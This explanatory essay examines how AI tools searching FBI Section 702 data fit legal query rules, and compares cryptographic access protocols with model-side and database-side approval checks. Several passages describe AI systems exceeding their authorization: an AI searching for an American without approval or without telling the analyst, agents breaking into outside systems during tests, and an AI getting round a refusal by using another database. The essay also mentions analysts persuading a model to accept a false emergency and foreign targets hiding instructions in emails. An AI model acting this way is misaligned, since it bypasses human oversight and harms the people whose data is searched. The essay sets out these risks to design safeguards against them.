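Summaries and rankings raise the same problem as the participants filter. Once the AI has retrieved the businessman's 5,000 messages, it can list the engineer's twelve without sending another search to the database. Whether that counts as a query may depend on how the court defined a search in its secret 2026 opinion.

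If AI summaries don't count as queries, the official figures will again leave out many cases where agents singled out an American. An AI could also single out far more people than agents did with a menu.

Unprompted searches are easier to classify. Suppose the AI reads that the businessman is waiting for parts from Ohio and decides to search for the engineer to give a complete answer. Using her name to retrieve raw data is a query, and the law requires approval in advance, so the AI should stop and ask the analyst to obtain it. An AI that tries to be thorough may not stop, and an analyst who receives only a finished report may never learn about the extra search.

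Even labeling messages can have legal effects. An automatic alert at the FBI marked items as empty to help staff manage their work. It sometimes marked emails that had no body text but did have header information, such as the sender's address. The FBI's deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed, which allowed the FBI to keep it longer. The court thought the alert had probably done little harm, because nearly empty messages contain little information. But if an AI read and labeled every message, and the deletion software treated them all as reviewed, the five-year limit might no longer apply to any of them.

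Congress or the court could fix much of this by defining a query by its result. The rules would then apply whenever software picks out information about a particular American from raw data, whether by search term, filter or summary. The definition would have to exclude passing mentions, or a lawyer might have to approve almost every summary of a foreign target's messages.

### Tying access to a court's approval with cryptography

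The steps so far assume that the AI obeys the result of its own check. Cryptography could instead make messages unreadable until someone with authority approves access. Researchers have proposed several designs, though not specifically for AI.

Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh published a draft of one design in 2014. CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a summary on a Princeton University blog, describes the design's three parties. In one example, a telephone company holds the records, the NSA wants one of them, and the FISA court decides whether the NSA may have it.

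1. The court approves access to one record and publishes a sealed version of its order.
2. The order lets the NSA unlock that record and no others.
3. The company does not necessarily learn which record the NSA has opened.
4. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it, and everyone can see which record it covered.

The NSA therefore needs a valid order to read a record, and every order the court issues leaves evidence. The researchers built one of their more advanced versions and found it reasonably fast even for national-scale data. Someone other than a court can also fill the court's role. CITP gives the example of a senior FBI official who approves an agent's demand for records, so an FBI lawyer could play that role in a search for the engineer.

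The design can't show that an order is justified. If a judge believed a false application, the cryptography would unlock the record just as it would for a truthful one. Richard Stallman, a campaigner for free software, objected in a comment on the post that the state could label a whistleblower a criminal and then get a warrant.

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) deals with targets whom investigators can't yet name. Suppose the police have lists of all the telephones near three bank robberies and want to know which telephones were near all three. In this design the numbers stay encrypted, and several independent agencies each hold one of the keys. The agencies have to work together to find the numbers that appear on every list, and they decrypt only those.

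The researchers also adapted contact chaining, which the NSA used in its phone records program. In their tests, a chain that produced 27,000 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes, and finding the matches among 150,000 encrypted numbers took less than ten. If the time grows in proportion, the earlier example of three steps with 40 contacts each, which reached 65,640 numbers, would take about five minutes. Computing time would therefore not have been a good reason to reject this kind of protection.

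But Segal and colleagues' method can't ensure that the investigators had good grounds for choosing the first number. The protection also fails if all the agencies agree to misuse their keys. If the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department held the only keys, a determined president might be able to pressure all three. At least one key should therefore belong to the court or another body outside the executive branch.

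*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) focuses on detecting violations. For every action they take, judges, investigators and companies each publish a *commitment*, a sealed digital record that its author can't alter later. Each keeps the secret needed to open their own records. They then use *zero-knowledge proofs* to show that a statement about a sealed record is true without revealing its contents. For example, a company could prove that it handed over only the accounts named in an order without disclosing whose accounts they were.

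The courts can also jointly compute statistics, such as the total number of surveillance orders, without revealing their individual figures to each other. The researchers tested their methods with a structure modeled on the federal courts and found that the methods ran efficiently at that scale.

None of these keys protects the surveillance data itself. An agent who reads the engineer's emails without publishing anything creates no false record that a proof could expose. This risk is smaller when a telephone company holds the data, because the agent has to ask the company for it and the company has its own record of the request. When the FBI searches its own database, there may be nobody outside the FBI to notice.

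All three designs work best when the investigator does not already have the data, but under Section 702 the FBI does. To use these designs, the FBI would have to store the messages encrypted and let someone else control the keys. Even then, the FBI may read the businessman's mailbox, which contains the engineer's twelve emails, so unlocking it to investigate him would unlock her emails too. The system could lock each American's messages separately, but it would first have to identify which people were Americans, and FBI staff still make mistakes about that.

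Encryption is harder to use with AI. Software can look up one encrypted address fairly easily, but an AI generally needs readable text to summarize messages or prepare them for a search by meaning. A copy prepared for the AI would therefore need the same protection as the original messages.

### A check in the model or in the database

A developer could train or instruct the AI model to check for approval before it searches. Alternatively, the database could release messages only after receiving a valid approval from another system.

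| | Check in the model | Check in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Can it judge whether the facts justify a search? | Often, but it makes mistakes | No |
| Can a user talk it into an exception? | Possibly | No, unless someone changes the approval record |
| Does it cover summaries of messages already retrieved? | It can | No |
| Does it work if the agency switches to another AI? | Only if the new model has the same check | Yes |

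A model can distinguish between investigating the engineer as a supplier and checking whether she would make a good tenant, whereas the database would release her emails for either reason if someone had approved the search. But a persuasive analyst might get the model to accept a false emergency. The model would also read messages from hostile foreigners, who could hide instructions to it in an email.

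Recent incidents are a reason not to rely on a model's obedience. In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The agents' tasks were very different from searching an FBI database, but the incidents show that a capable agent may exceed its authorized limits while pursuing a task. If a warrant-checking AI had access to every message, it might respond to a refusal by looking for the engineer's emails in another database.

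The AI should therefore start each task with no access to raw data. The database would give it access to the businessman's messages for the summary and remove that access when the task ended. The AI would need separate approval to search for the engineer, and nothing it wrote or decided could replace that approval. The NSA's 2009 block worked this way in principle, although it did not cover every database that held the phone records.

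Once the AI has the businessman's messages, the database can't control what the AI does with them. A second program could inspect the AI's answer before the analyst sees it and hold any answer that lists one American's messages. That program could also make mistakes, but neither the AI nor the analyst could turn it off.

The best arrangement would use both kinds of check. The database would enforce the approval, and the model would look for weak reasons, missing facts and requests that went beyond what the lawyer had approved. The model could stop a search that the database would allow, but it could not override a block by the database.

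### How errors add up

In the year after RISAA, about 1.34% of the FBI's searches for Americans broke the rules. At that rate, the 7,413 searches the FBI ran in 2025 would include about 99 violations.

In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran about 3.17 million searches for Americans. At the same error rate, those searches would have produced about 42,500 violations. The comparison is rough because the 2021 figure includes repeated terms. AI could easily bring back searching on that scale. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November, more than two dozen advocacy groups warned congressional leaders that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyze Americans' data.

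An AI would have to be very reliable to match even the present error rate of 1.34%. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each of the first four steps right, and that its errors are independent. It would get all four right with probability 0.99^4, or about 96%, so it would mishandle about 4% of requests. To match the present rate, it could make no more than about one error in 300 at each step.

Errors may also come in clusters. In one FBI field division, reviewers found that 46 of 396 searches (11.6%) failed the query standard, compared with 0.9% across all the divisions they reviewed. If every office used the same AI, one misunderstood rule could cause errors in all of them at once.

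Even a reliable check would stop many proper searches, because most searches are proper. If the AI caught 90% of the 99 violations in 7,413 searches and wrongly stopped 2% of the other searches, it would stop 89 improper searches and 146 proper ones, so about three in five refusals would be mistakes. Analysts might soon assume that a refusal meant the AI was wrong. The AI should therefore send doubtful requests to a lawyer and refuse only clear violations outright.

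People could review all the results at the present scale, but not at the scale of 2021. The Justice Department reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans in RISAA's first year. At the 2021 scale, it would have to review 3.17 million, about 350 times as many. Reviewers could check a random sample instead. If they checked 3,000 searches and found that 1.34% were improper, they could estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But they would find only about 40 of the 42,500 improper searches expected at that rate.
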